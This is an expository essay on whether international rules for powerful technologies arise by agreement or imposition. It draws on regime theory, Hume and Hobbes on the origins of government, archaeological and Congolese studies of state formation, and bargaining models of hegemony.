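# Whether Governance of Powerful Technologies Is Agreed or Imposed

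## What it means for a rule to be agreed or imposed

The governance of a technology consists of the rules on who may build, own, sell or use it, and whatever makes people follow them. Within a country, a legislature can write the rules, and police and courts can enforce them. But nuclear weapons, toxic chemicals and artificial intelligence have effects across borders, and there is no world government to write and enforce rules between countries. Scholars of international relations call this absence of any authority above states anarchy. Rules between states therefore have to come from the states themselves. They may bargain until they find terms each will accept, or a strong state may make refusal so harmful to the others that they go along with its terms.

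Agreed rules are slow to make because states must bargain over them. Levy, Young and Zuern (1994) note in *The Study of International Regimes* that two decades or more can easily pass before states settle their terms, as happened with Antarctica and the northern fur seal. A strong state may be able to impose rules faster, but rules that depend on its strength may not survive its decline.

### Regimes, dominant powers and outside options

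In this field, a *regime* is the set of rules, institutions and expectations that governs one area of international affairs, rather than a government. The standard definition, from Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), has four parts: principles (beliefs about facts, causes and what is right), norms (general rights and duties), rules (specific orders and prohibitions) and procedures for making decisions together. In the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, the belief that more nuclear-armed states would make nuclear war more likely is a principle. The duty of states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them is a norm, and a requirement to declare stocks of uranium to inspectors is a rule. On Krasner's account, a regime does not change with every shift in power or interest, so two armies that stop shelling each other for a week because both are short of ammunition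 do not have a regime.

A *dominant power*, or hegemon, is a state strong enough in some area to set rules there and make others worse off for refusing them. Lewis & Clark College's *International Order*, a memo drawn from work by the political scientists Kyle Lascurettes and Michael Poznansky, reserves the word for an actor with both the capacity and the will to impose order. A state can have one without the other. Krasner summarises the economist Charles Kindleberger's account of the 1930s, in which Britain was willing but unable to stabilise the world economy, the United States was able but unwilling, and the depression followed.

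An *outside option* is what a state gets if it stays out of an arrangement. For a small country deciding whether to join a ban on a pesticide, the outside option is to keep using the pesticide. If its largest customer then refuses to buy crops from any country outside the ban, that option gets much worse, even though the ban itself has not changed. Much of the argument over whether a regime is agreed or imposed is about outside options and who set them.

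### Spontaneous, negotiated and imposed orders

In *Regime dynamics*, Young (1982) sorted regimes by how they arise, and most later work starts from that division. Suppose, for example, that several neighbouring countries begin to use cargo drones.

In a *spontaneous order*, rules grow out of practice, without a meeting or a designer. For example, operators flying north might happen to keep to the lower altitudes. Others notice that this means fewer near misses, and after a few years everybody does it. The idea is much older than the study of regimes. Barry (1982) recounts that the economist Friedrich Hayek took it from the eighteenth-century writer Adam Ferguson, who observed that people's actions produce many social structures that no person designed.

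In a *negotiated order*, the parties bargain over the rules that will bind them. The same countries spend two years arguing about how heavy a drone may be. The mountainous country wins a higher limit and gives up night flights in return.

In an *imposed order*, one or a few dominant parties get the others to follow their rules through force, threats or inducements. For example, the only country that makes the batteries might sell them only to countries that copy its safety code word for word, so the others copy it. Krasner, setting out Young's idea, distinguishes open pressure through sanctions and rewards from a quieter method, in which the dominant party arranges the choices so that weaker parties do what it wants without being ordered to.

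Inducements make it harder to tell agreement from imposition, because negotiators often offer each other rewards. A sensible test seems to be whether the weaker parties could change the terms. The battery maker is imposing a code if it offers a discount along with terms that nobody may amend, but the process is at least partly a negotiation if the others get three clauses struck out before they sign. An imposed rule need not be harmful. The survey by Levy and colleagues allows for a benign reading in which a leading state supplies rules that benefit others too, much as a large landowner might pay for a sea wall that also protects the neighbours.

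The Lewis & Clark memo has a more recent version of the scheme, which classifies orders by whether influence lies with one actor or many and whether anyone intended the result. Three of the four combinations roughly match Young's orders. The fourth is an order that depends on a dominant actor that didn't intend to create it. For example, foreign drone makers might follow the battery maker's code simply because its home market is the largest, even if nobody there had asked them to.

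### Why a signature does not settle the matter

Imposed orders usually come with formal documents. In a survey written with Levy and Zuern twelve years later, Young treats the three routes as tools of analysis and expects most real regimes to combine elements of all three. The survey also warns against overlooking the imposition behind formal agreements.

Stein (1990), in *Why Nations Cooperate*, points out that a sovereign state makes its own decisions, but that others can still leave it with only bad options. After independence, many former colonies made their own decisions, but other countries' decisions largely determined the results. A government in that position may read, debate and sign a treaty without having had a tolerable alternative. Milder versions are common. Britain bargained over and accepted the rules of the Bretton Woods institutions, which governed money and lending after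 the Second World War, but Krasner cites the finding that those rules reflected American preferences much more than British ones.

Dominant powers also have a motive to get weaker states to sign agreements. Goodhart (2021), in a dissertation on how hegemons and empires justify their rule, argues that powerful states try to present their dominance as rightful authority instead of relying on threats alone. Signed consent from weaker states would help them do this, so a dominant power may work to get it even when it could impose a rule without it.

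Parties can also sign explicit rules that none of them expects the others to keep. Levy and colleagues call these "dead letter" regimes and cite the many truces of the Bosnian war, whose rules counted for little. They place tacit regimes, which work without a formal text, at the other extreme. Their example is how the United States and the Soviet Union treated each other's spheres of influence after 1945.

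Some scholars would go further and drop the distinction. Susan Strange, whose critique appeared in the same 1982 journal issue as Young's article, held that talk of regimes hides the underlying power and interests, and that regimes collapse easily once bargaining power shifts. If that were generally true, it would matter little whether states had negotiated a regime or had it forced on them. But her claim is about why regimes last, and one can check it separately from how they began.

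### Four questions for every case

A single label for a whole regime hides too much. It is more useful to ask four things.

1. Who wrote the rules? The evidence is in the drafts: whose proposals survived, and what the weaker parties managed to change.
2. Why did the others join? This means comparing what they expected inside the regime with their outside option, and finding out whether someone had deliberately made that option worse.
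3. Who enforces the rules? It may be one strong state, the members acting against each other's breaches, an inspectorate, or nobody, if breaking the rules does not pay.
4. Why do the rules last? Continuing pressure is one possible answer. Others are continuing benefit, habit, and the cost of building a replacement.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main set of rules on trade barriers after the Second World War, can look imposed or agreed depending on whether one considers who led its creation, why countries joined, or how it was enforced. The United States, by far the strongest economy of the 1940s, led its creation, so it looks like the work of a dominant power. But by Stein's account, countries joined because they wanted to avoid a repeat of the 1930s, when they had raised barriers against each other until trade collapsed. The rules also did not need an outside enforcer,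 since a country that raises a barrier gains only until its trading partners raise their own.

The GATT survived the decline of American economic dominance from the 1970s and the economic crises of the late 1970s and early 1990s. Keohane argues in *After Hegemony* that a hegemon may help explain why a regime exists, but that the regime can outlast the hegemon's decline. Through an established regime, governments learn about each other, make further deals more easily and have a steadier sense of what to expect. Keeping a regime is also easier than building a new one. The GATT's survival is fairly strong evidence against Strange's view, at least for trade.

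Not every imposed order outlives its founder. Krasner reports the argument that the norms of colonialism collapsed because the European states behind them lost power, and Young expected imposed orders to break up when power shifts substantially. But Young also thought that people under successful ones develop habits of obedience and come to see as legitimate what they first accepted under pressure. In the eighteenth century, David Hume had argued something similar about governments. Krasner doubts whether an imposed order without such habits counts as a regime by his definition.

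Whether a rule is agreed or imposed can also change over a regime's life. Levy and colleagues find that threats are of limited use once the rules are written and governments have to carry them out at home. On air pollution and deforestation, strong states sometimes got further by helping weaker ones build the capacity to comply than by threatening them.

### Rules of coordination and rules of restraint

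How much enforcement a regime needs depends on the kind of rule it contains. Stein's 1982 article *Coordination and collaboration* sets out the main distinction.

Suppose two neighbouring countries want to broadcast by radio. If both use the same frequency, listeners hear neither. Each may want the better frequency, but both would rather have the worse one than jam each other. Once they have settled who uses which, neither gains by switching to the other's frequency, because it would spoil its own broadcast too. This is a rule of *coordination*, and countries largely keep to it without outside enforcement. The use of English in international air traffic control is another example. A country unhappy with such a rule will openly threaten to abandon it in the hope of getting a better one, since cheating in secret would achieve nothing.

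Power can still shape a rule that the parties choose themselves. Stein illustrates what he calls "coordination for the powerful" with an imagined crossroads where Cadillacs always drive on and Volkswagens always wait. The rule prevents collisions, but the same drivers always get their way.

Rules of *restraint* (Stein's term is "collaboration") have a different structure. Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each build a new weapon or hold back. The numbers below show how each state ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each cell.

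| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by building, getting 4 instead of 3. If B builds, A again does better by building, getting 2 instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both build and get 2, although each would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this the prisoners' dilemma. A promise to hold back does not remove the problem, because each state still gains by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. Stein concludes that a regime of this kind has to define cheating precisely and assure each party that it can spot the other's cheating immediately. His examples are the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. The means of checking that others are keeping to a rule are called *verification*.

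The two kinds of rule are less separate in practice than in theory. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that in nearly every attempt at cooperation, states must first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt and then enforce it. He thinks very few agreements are self-enforcing. An issue can also move from one kind to the other. As newly independent countries sought room on a crowded radio band in the 1970s, some came to regard being off the air as worse than interference. They preferred to broadcast over an occupied frequency and hope the other station gave up, so a rule that had been self-enforcing no longer was.

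Governing dangerous technologies mostly requires restraint, because the features that endanger others often make a technology valuable to its owner. A weapon is worth most to a state whose rivals lack it, and a factory saves money by dumping toxic waste that harms people downstream. Governance also requires coordination, such as agreeing on common warning labels for hazardous cargo, but this doesn't settle who gives up what.

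States can sometimes maintain restraint by themselves, through the threat of retaliation. Fearon gives the example of spy satellites, where each side leaves the other's alone because it wants to keep its own. This works only if each can hurt the other and expects to go on dealing with it. Stein doubts that this is common where survival is at stake, since a state that trusts the wrong rival may not survive to retaliate. A dominant power can instead secure restraint by changing the payoffs in the table. If it can credibly threaten to penalize building heavily enough to bring the 4 below 3 and the 2 below 1, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. So even when every party would gain from mutual restraint, the need for enforcement gives a dominant power the chance to impose it.

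Stein came to think that even the prisoners' dilemma was too hopeful a picture of arms races. If each state cares mainly about being ahead of the other, there is no outcome that both prefer to racing, so they have nothing to negotiate. He thought arms control could end such a race only if one state was prepared to accept an inferior position.

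## Hume on how governments begin, and what later evidence shows

Long before anyone studied regimes between states, people argued over whether governments came to rule people by agreement or by force. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume criticized the views of both British parties of his day. The Tories traced government to God, which made resisting a king close to sacrilege, while the Whigs traced it to a contract in which subjects had kept the right to resist a ruler who wronged them. Hume thought something like the Whigs' contract had once existed, but it explained almost nothing about the governments people lived under.

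### Why equals could only agree

Hume argues that people without a government could have come under someone's authority only by accepting it, for the sake of peace and order. He reasons that people differ little in bodily strength, and not much in mental ability until education separates them. One man, with only his own strength and courage, could never make a multitude obey him. Established rulers can command multitudes by force because they have fleets and armies, but they have these only because people already obey them, so such force cannot explain the first government.

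Hume thinks a chieftain probably won influence during a war and ruled more by persuasion than by command. He stepped in only when a particular occasion called for it. People found this useful, so he did it more often, and going along with him became a habit. Hume calls their acquiescence voluntary and "therefore precarious", and he doubts that a society has a government until the chieftain can use force on those who refuse. In Young's scheme, this is closer to a spontaneous order than to a negotiated one, since nobody met to bargain over terms or wrote them down.

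Hume's late essay *Of the Origin of Government* describes how the voluntary stage ends. Hume supposes that a long war accustoms people to following a leader. If the leader is fair as well as brave, they bring him their disputes in peacetime too, and he builds his authority "by a mixture of force and consent". Once he has a revenue, he can reward his helpers and punish the disobedient, and most people no longer have a choice about submitting.

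War plays a part in Hume's account even while government rests on consent. In *Of the source of allegiance*, a section of his early major work, the *Treatise*, he argues that government first arose from quarrels between societies rather than within them. His example is the peoples of North America, who by his account lived peacefully without rulers and obeyed a captain only while fighting. He writes that "camps are the true mothers of cities". A link between war and the rise of states therefore does not prove that rulers conquered their own subjects, because people may also accept a leader in order to fight someone else.

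### Conquest, and the few cases of consent

Hume claims, however, that almost all governments on record began in conquest or usurpation, without any fair consent from the people. He points to small kingdoms growing into empires, empires breaking up, and tribes migrating, and asks where in all this anyone can find a voluntary association.

Hume explains how a usurper can win even when people are nearly equal and his subjects outnumber his followers a hundred to one. The usurper prevents his enemies from communicating openly, so they cannot learn how many they are, and he gives them no time to gather. Even his own followers may want him gone, but none of them knows what the others intend. Suppose that 900 of a tyrant's 1,000 guards would join a mutiny if they knew that half the guards would. As long as nobody can safely ask, all 1,000 keep guarding him. So the inequality that makes conquest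 possible can be in people's ability to act together, even when the weaker side is far larger.

Hume then examines his opponents' favorite cases. In the Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced King James II with William and Mary, which the Whigs saw as government by consent. Hume points out that only the succession to the crown changed, and that a majority of seven hundred men decided it for nearly ten million. He does not doubt that most of the ten million were content, but they did not get to choose, and the new government punished anyone who refused to submit. He finds little more consent in Athens, where he reckons that less than a tenth of those who had to obey the laws, counting women, slaves and foreigners, ever voted on them.

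The Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities, is the case closest to relations between states. Hume considered it the freest democracy of the ancient world but noted, citing the Greek historian Polybius, that it forced some cities to join. An order that its founders negotiated can therefore still be imposed on later members.

Hume regards consent, where it exists, as the best foundation a government can have. But he claims that it has very seldom existed to any degree, and almost never completely, so most governments must rest on something else. He adds that people's wishes count least when a new government begins. Rulers under a settled constitution often consult the people, but in a revolution or a conquest, soldiers and political schemers usually decide.

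### How submission becomes a duty

At first, Hume argues, people obey a new government mostly out of fear. Over time, they come to accept a family they once saw as usurpers or foreign conquerors as their lawful princes. They then consent willingly because they already believe that the ruler has gained a right to rule through long possession, rather than through their consent.

Time does not always have this effect. Hume imagines a usurper who holds a country for ten or twelve years, with garrisons so well placed that nobody even complains. If an army brought back the old prince, the people would greet him with joy. In England, the house of Lancaster ruled for about sixty years, yet supporters of the rival house of York seemed to multiply. Until the threat of force is gone, an observer cannot tell from a country's quiet whether its people accept their ruler or only fear him.

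Defenders of the contract could reply that anyone who stays in a country has tacitly agreed to its government. Hume answers that staying shows consent only where people think they have a choice. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot really leave. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off. In the vocabulary of regimes, the man's outside option is so bad that his staying aboard is no evidence that he accepts the captain's authority. Hume thinks the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws beforehand, yet governments rely on the foreigner's loyalty much less than on that of their natives.

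Hume bases the duty to obey on the need for order rather than on consent, since a large society could not survive without magistrates. Society also depends on people keeping their promises, so he sees no point in deriving one duty from the other. In the *Treatise*, he allows that a promise may have been the first ground of obedience, but he holds that allegiance "takes root of itself" once people understand what government does for them. On his account, an imposed rule could come to bind people who never agreed to it.

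A defender of social contract theory can fairly object that a useful government may still have wronged the people it conquered. Much of Hume's case is that ordinary people in almost every country have never thought of their duty to obey as a promise. That seems to be better evidence of why they obey than of whether they should.

Hume argues in *On the First Principles of Government* that all governments rest on opinion, including military ones. The governed always have more force than their governors, so the governors need them to hold certain beliefs. These include the belief that the government benefits them, and about as much as any other they could easily get, and the belief that the rulers have a right to power, which grows stronger the longer a government lasts. Fear alone cannot sustain a government, because a tyrant has only one man's strength and people fear him only if they expect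 others to obey him. Even a sultan of Egypt who could drive his subjects like animals had to lead his own soldiers by their opinion.

This is compatible with a history full of conquest, because a conqueror needs the willing support of the people who carry the weapons, but not of everyone else. An imposed order usually contains a smaller agreed order among those who impose it.

### Hobbes's two routes

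A century before Hume, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that rule by force could also rest on consent. His *Leviathan* (1651) describes two ways a ruler gains sovereignty. In sovereignty by institution, people who are afraid of each other agree with one another to obey one man or one assembly. In sovereignty by acquisition, people who are afraid of a conqueror promise to obey him in return for their lives. Hobbes thought the two differed only in whom people feared, and that the promise was binding in both cases.

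Hobbes thought that a captive taken in war owes his captor obedience only once he has promised it and the captor has trusted him enough to take off his chains. Until then, he owes nothing and may escape if he can. By that reasoning, the man on the ship would owe the captain obedience as soon as he had promised it to avoid the sea. Hume would give the promise little weight because the man had no alternative, although he might have other good reasons to obey whoever was steering.

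For rules between states, Hobbes and Hume differ on how much a signature matters. On Hobbes's view, a treaty that a beaten country signs is an agreement like any other. Hume's reasoning suggests looking instead at the country's alternatives to the treaty, which seem a better guide to whether it will keep to the treaty once it is no longer afraid.

### Canals and tribute in early Iraq

Neither philosopher had evidence about the first governments, which predate written history. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, used archaeology to test two kinds of theory about them. In cooperative theories, people give up resources and some independence to a government that provides what they cannot provide separately. In extractive theories, an elite creates a government to tax everyone else. The evidence often fits both, because a rich and crowded place offers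 more to cooperate over and more to take.

Their test uses a change in a river's course in southern Iraq, where there was too little rain for farming and early farmers took water straight from the river. Around 2850 BCE the river broke through its banks and took a new course below the break, typically 30 to 40 kilometres away. Farmers above the break kept their water, while those below it could move away, take up herding, or dig a canal so long that several communities had to cooperate on it. The shift therefore increased the need for a coordinating government in the same places where it left an elite with less to tax. If the first states were extractive, they should have appeared along the rivers, where the harvests were.

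Allen and colleagues divided the plain into five-kilometre squares and followed them through five archaeological periods, from 3900 to 2700 BCE. They compared squares that lost the river with squares whose access to water did not change, before and after the shift. Losing the river raised the chance that a square belonged to a state by 14 percentage points. This effect is large but not overwhelming, because states were spreading anyway. The mean share of squares under a state was 6 percent over all five periods, but 24 percent in the final one. The effect came almost entirely from new states, such as Umma, Nippur and Adab, rather than from the expansion of old ones.

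Other archaeological evidence also fits the cooperative account. The chance of having a canal nearby rose by 12 percentage points. The chance that the nearest city had left clay tablets, which mostly recorded tribute in this period, rose by 21 percentage points, compared with a mean of 19 percent. States also formed where villages lay in a line that one canal could serve, but the effect disappeared where each village would have needed its own canal.

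The new governments seem to have had little power to coerce. Extended kin groups, or lineages, had previously run their own affairs. The head of one lineage, the *lugal* (literally "big man"), now led the state, but he could not directly enforce orders on individuals and had to work through the heads of the other lineages. He seems much like Hume's chieftain, who persuades more than he commands.

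This is good evidence that a need for cooperation brought states about, and weaker evidence that people consented to them. A tablet that records tribute doesn't show whether the payer was willing. Canals may also make farmers easier to control than a river does, because whoever holds a canal's intake can cut off their water. The historian Karl Wittfogel argued that states built on large irrigation works became repressive. The chance that the nearest city had a defensive wall also rose by 11 percentage points, so the farmers may have wanted protection from attack as well as water.

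Allen and colleagues do not claim that these states remained cooperative. A government needs some power to enforce in order to do its job, and it can later use that power to repress or extract. They cite historians who find that assemblies stopped making decisions and slavery became more central from about 2000 BCE. Later rulers still built canals for people who lost their water. Over six river shifts, the last around 450 CE, losing the river raised the chance of a canal by 11 percentage points. Heldring, writing about the study on the blog Broadstreet, describes states that gradually gathered power until they could both provide for people and repress them. In this account, states begin with consent, or something near it, and use force later, as Hume's chieftain does once he has a revenue.

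### War and the growth of states

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used data on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE from Seshat, a databank of world history. For each society, they measured its size, its levels of hierarchy and how specialised its government was. They then tested which of 17 possible causes predicted those measures a century later, trying more than 100,000 combinations.

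War and farming were the best predictors. The strongest was the arrival of iron weapons and cavalry. The range of a society's military technology, the productivity of its farming and the number of years since farming began were also predictors. The best models did not include irrigation or public works such as roads and water supplies. When Turchin and colleagues compared models built on farming and war with models built on farming and public services, the public-services models fitted so much worse that they had essentially no statistical support.

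In each major region of Eurasia, very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. Large states cannot have caused this advance in weapons, because stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian seas invented mounted warfare.

The process happened quickly in Hawaii. Before James Cook's ships arrived in 1778, at least four chiefdoms divided the islands, and the largest island was sometimes united and sometimes split. While the chiefs fought with similar weapons, none had united the whole archipelago. Soon after Western weapons became available, Kamehameha I used them to bring all the islands into his kingdom.

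The clash with the Iraqi findings is smaller than it appears, because Turchin and colleagues explain how societies grew larger and more hierarchical, not how the first governments began. Hume himself answered these two questions differently. Turchin and colleagues also measured war indirectly, through the variety and sophistication of weapons and armour, though they report a correlation above 0.9 between this and a direct measure of the intensity of warfare.

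Their theory also does not specify how a large state formed. It holds that war eliminates badly organised societies and spares those with effective central institutions, but a society might acquire such institutions because a conqueror imposed them or because frightened neighbours agreed to unite. Other studies provide only a limited independent check. The 2026 review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat.

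### Armed groups in eastern Congo

In *On the Origins of the State* (2018 manuscript; article published in 2020), Sánchez de la Sierra studied armed groups that had begun to act like governments within living memory in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government had lost control of much of the territory. His team reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites since 1995, mostly from residents' memories, and checked the accounts against private interviews with households.

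He builds on the economist Mancur Olson's idea of the *stationary bandit*. A bandit passing through takes everything, but one who stays and takes a regular share wants people to keep producing, so he gains from protecting them against other bandits.

How armed groups governed mining areas depended heavily on whether they could see what was mined. In 2000, the announcement of Sony's PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, a mineral used in the console, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Armed groups fought over the coltan areas. The victors settled at the mines, provided security, and taxed the coltan on the road out, because it left in heavy sacks that nobody could hide. When the price of gold rose later in the decade, the groups settled instead in the villages where miners spent their money, because a miner can easily conceal a day's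 gold. There they sold work permits, taxed people and market sales, and set up administrations to collect the money.

Some of these groups developed elaborate administrations. In 2017, NDC-Rénové, for example, had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults, about sixteen for each member. It ran a census, a legal system and campaigns to persuade villagers of its mission, and its general invoked the ancestors of the local ethnic group. The group had about 2,000 assault rifles, but it evidently still thought it worthwhile to influence what Hume called opinion.

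Whether people accepted their rulers depended on who the rulers were. Households judged village self-defence militias legitimate in 75 percent of the episodes when one controlled their village. The figure was 69 percent for national army soldiers, who were running protection rackets for their own gain, 20 percent for regional militias, and 17 percent for groups tied to foreign interests.

Sánchez de la Sierra also built an index of welfare from cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. It rose by 0.24 standard deviations under a militia and by 0.32 under the soldiers, but did not rise under the foreign-linked groups. The gain under militias came from the regional ones, which few villagers considered legitimate. Most villagers did consider the village militias legitimate, but those militias brought no measurable gain, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anybody.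 Apparently, a regime can improve people's welfare or win their acceptance without doing both.

The benefits of imposed rule also proved fragile. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues studied a military operation that stopped rebels in the same region from taxing villages. The rebels began plundering the villages instead. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues conclude that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft only if they expect to stay in control for a long time. A dominant party that others are pushing out may be more dangerous than one that feels secure.

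The groups in eastern Congo had existing states to copy, so they were not creating government from scratch. NDC-Rénové's tax tokens, for example, resembled those of the Belgian colonial administration. Two decades are also too short to test Hume's claim that time turns conquerors into lawful princes. But the cases confirm that force can create something close to a government, and that some of the people under it will call it legitimate fairly soon.

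### From persons to states

All this concerns rule over people, and states differ from people in several ways that matter to the argument. Most obviously, they are far from equal. Hobbes thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others, but few small states could do anything comparable to a large one. Hume's reason for expecting governments to begin by consent therefore fails for states in general, though it may hold for two or three that are closely matched.

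States, however, are harder to rule in the way Hume's usurper rules a crowd. He survives because his subjects cannot meet or learn each other's intentions. Governments keep ambassadors in each other's capitals, know roughly how strong the others are, and can hold a conference when they like. They may still fail to combine against a dominant power, because each would prefer that another bore the burden of resisting.

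States also write their agreements down. Hume could mock the original contract because nobody remembered making it and no record of it survived, and he denied that fathers' consent could bind their children forever. A treaty has a date, a text and signatures to show that an agreement took place, and many treaties include terms for leaving. Hume's doubts about the peasant and the sleeper still apply, since a signature does not prove that a government had a tolerable alternative.

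States also keep the rules between them less reliably than people keep their country's laws. In a lecture reproduced in AdamSmithWorks' *Of the Laws of Nations*, Hume's friend Adam Smith observed that hardly any rule among nations has the consent of all of them and is kept at all times, which he thought inevitable without a common legislature or judge. Hume held that treaties bind princes, since princes make them for the advantages they expect, but that a prince may break one for a slighter reason than would excuse a private person. He reasoned that states need each other less than people do. Hobbes had noticed this too, writing that kings confront each other like gladiators but their subjects can still work and trade behind the frontiers, so the lack of a common ruler is less miserable for states than for individuals.

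Some rules hold among states anyway. In *Of Political Society*, Hume lists the safety of ambassadors, the ban on poisoned weapons and the sparing of soldiers who surrender. He thought states had adopted these rules because they were useful in their dealings with each other. Most of the authority that one state has over others resembles the early chieftain's. It works case by case, depends on the others finding it useful or fearing to refuse, and seldom comes with regular revenue or a police force.

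Habit may also work more slowly on states. Hume observed that human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms, so no generation is free to start afresh. New people keep arriving into an existing order and conform to it. States are not continually replaced in this way, and a government can resent an unequal treaty for a century. But the officials who apply a treaty retire, and their successors learn its rules as part of the job.

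### Consent under parity, force under inequality

Hume's accounts of the first governments and of later ones together suggest that order begins by consent when the parties are at parity and by force when they are unequal, though he did not state this as a general law. Parity here means that no party can force the others to comply without suffering greater losses than it would accept.

The half about parity is close to true by definition. If nobody can impose a rule, any rule the parties share must have some kind of acceptance behind it. But they may not have a rule at all. The farmers of southern Iraq formed no new states where each village needed its own canal, and the peoples in Hume's *Treatise* went without a government whenever they were at peace.

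The half about inequality is an empirical claim and much less secure. A stronger party can impose a rule, but it may still bargain if making concessions would leave it better off than using force. It may also need the weaker parties to cooperate, as the *lugal* needed the lineage heads to supply labour for the canals. The claim is therefore best read as a tendency, which should be strongest where the stronger party mainly wants others to refrain from something it can observe.

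Counting people or weapons is a poor way to decide which condition holds. The usurper in Hume's essay wins despite being outnumbered a hundred to one, because his side can act together and the other cannot. Parity can also end abruptly, as it did in Hawaii when one chief used imported weapons against the rest, so the relevant balance of power is the one that existed when the order began.

None of the three studies measured the balance of force among the founders, so none tests the claim directly. The Iraqi lineages appear to have been roughly equal, but that is an inference from how they governed themselves. The claim fits the Congolese groups well, since they plainly had more force than the villagers they taxed. Evidence against the claim would be a case where one party forced a rule on others who could have resisted with losses they could bear, or where a dominant power let weaker parties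 rewrite terms it could easily have dictated.

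## How bargaining theory connects power and consent

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory about how parties divide something they all want. It can help predict when a strong party will use force and when it will make concessions. It starts from each party's outside option, which is what that party would have without a deal, because a party that can manage alone can hold out for better terms.

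In bargaining theory, power and consent are hard to separate. *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane 1982) treats an imposed regime as one that states agree to within constraints that powerful actors have set. A state can still refuse to join, but Keohane stresses that a free choice does not imply equal positions or equal results. Powerful states can set the constraints by paying for an order themselves, by picking the deal that suits them, by making it worse for others to stay out, or by threatening to attack.

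### Dominant powers that pay for order

Hegemonic stability theory holds that strong international regimes are most likely when one state dominates. It draws on the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who don't pay for them. Suppose naval patrols against pirates would be worth 100 to the world and cost 30. If fifty states each got 2 of the benefit, none would pay for the patrols. But a state with a huge merchant fleet might get 42. It would gain 12 even if it paid the full cost, so it would send the patrols, and the other states would be protected for free.

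The theory's advocates generalised from only two periods of unusually open trade, one under British leadership in the late 1800s and one under American leadership in the mid-1900s. Keohane noted that researchers had begun to question whether Britain had been dominant.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory, in which the dominant power bears the cost, as in the example, from a coercive version, in which it makes others contribute, perhaps by charging their ships a fee. The other states get 58 from the patrols, so the dominant power could collect 50 from them, keep 20 after paying for the patrols, and still leave them slightly better off as a group than with no patrols. Coercion can therefore be mutually beneficial, though the benefits may be very unequal.

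Snidal mainly objects that both versions assume states cannot act collectively, which he thinks is probably false. Suppose the dominant power declines until it and two others each get 14 from the patrols. None would pay the full cost of 30 alone, but if each pays 10, each gains 4. None can safely drop out, because the other two would get only 28 between them, less than the cost, and would stop paying. A small group can therefore supply the same order as a dominant power, provided its members can see who has paid.

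*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* applies a similar idea to the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, which it describes as a possible "group hegemon". It adds that the group needs an institution that makes collaboration possible, as well as power and global interests. Such a group can also share the work of coercion, as the two superpowers did over nuclear weapons.

Keohane had a different objection, that the theory explains the supply of regimes but not the demand for them. It therefore cannot explain why regimes change later than power does, why some institutions in the same field outlast others, or why his own day had many more regimes than the period of supposed British leadership.

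The patrols can illustrate his later argument that regimes outlast the power that built them. Suppose the first year costs 30, because someone has to build bases and persuade captains to use common signals, but each later year costs only 12. A state that gains 20 a year from the patrols and considers only the coming year would not start them. But if it had started them when it was stronger, it would continue them. The regime could then survive a large decline in its founder's power, but perhaps not a crisis that forced its members to rebuild it.

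### Choosing among deals that benefit everyone

Even when all states want rules, they may disagree about which ones. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argues that this was the main problem in international communications. States were disputing which point to choose on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where no party can gain without another losing.

Suppose two countries have to divide a band of radio frequencies. Plan X gives country A a benefit of 8 and country B a benefit of 4, and plan Y does the reverse. With no plan, interference leaves each with 2. Both countries would gain from either plan, so an observer can learn little from their agreement about why they chose one over the other. If A is rich enough to build its stations to plan X before B has built any, B can follow the plan and get 4 or refuse and get 2. B would then consent to plan X and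 gain from it, even though A used its power to secure the larger benefit.

Krasner compared four areas of communications. States created regimes for dividing the radio spectrum and for telecommunications, where no state could settle the division on its own. The principles and rules of these regimes changed as national power changed. States created no regimes for broadcasting across borders or for remote sensing, which includes photographing other countries from satellites. In those areas, power was very unequal and states did not agree on basic principles.

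The difference probably arises because even a weak country has some power to spoil a strong one's broadcasts through interference, while a country without satellites cannot spoil another's satellite photographs. The state that has the satellites already gets what it wants, so it has little reason to negotiate or impose rules. A very unequal distribution of power can therefore leave a technology without international rules.

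### Joining freely and still losing

In Krasner's kind of dispute, the weaker party still gains something. Lloyd Gruber explained how it can lose from a deal it joins voluntarily. In *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* and the book *Ruling the World* (2000), he argued that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning that they can gain by acting without the others and, in doing so, deprive them of the status quo.

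Suppose a few leading countries consider a common market that a smaller country, the follower, would rather not have.

| | Leaders | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the common market** | 1 | 1 |
| **Leaders go ahead, follower stays out** | 3 | −1 |
| **Leaders go ahead, follower joins** | 4 | 0 |

The follower would most like things to stay as they were. Once the leaders have gone ahead, it can only choose between staying out, which gives it −1 because customers and investors leave for the common market, and joining, which gives it 0. So it joins, and ends up 1 worse off than before. The leaders only need to gain by going ahead without the follower; they don't need to threaten it or wish it harm. If going ahead without it had given the leaders 0 instead of 3, the follower could have refused to join, and the leaders would have done better to leave things as they were.

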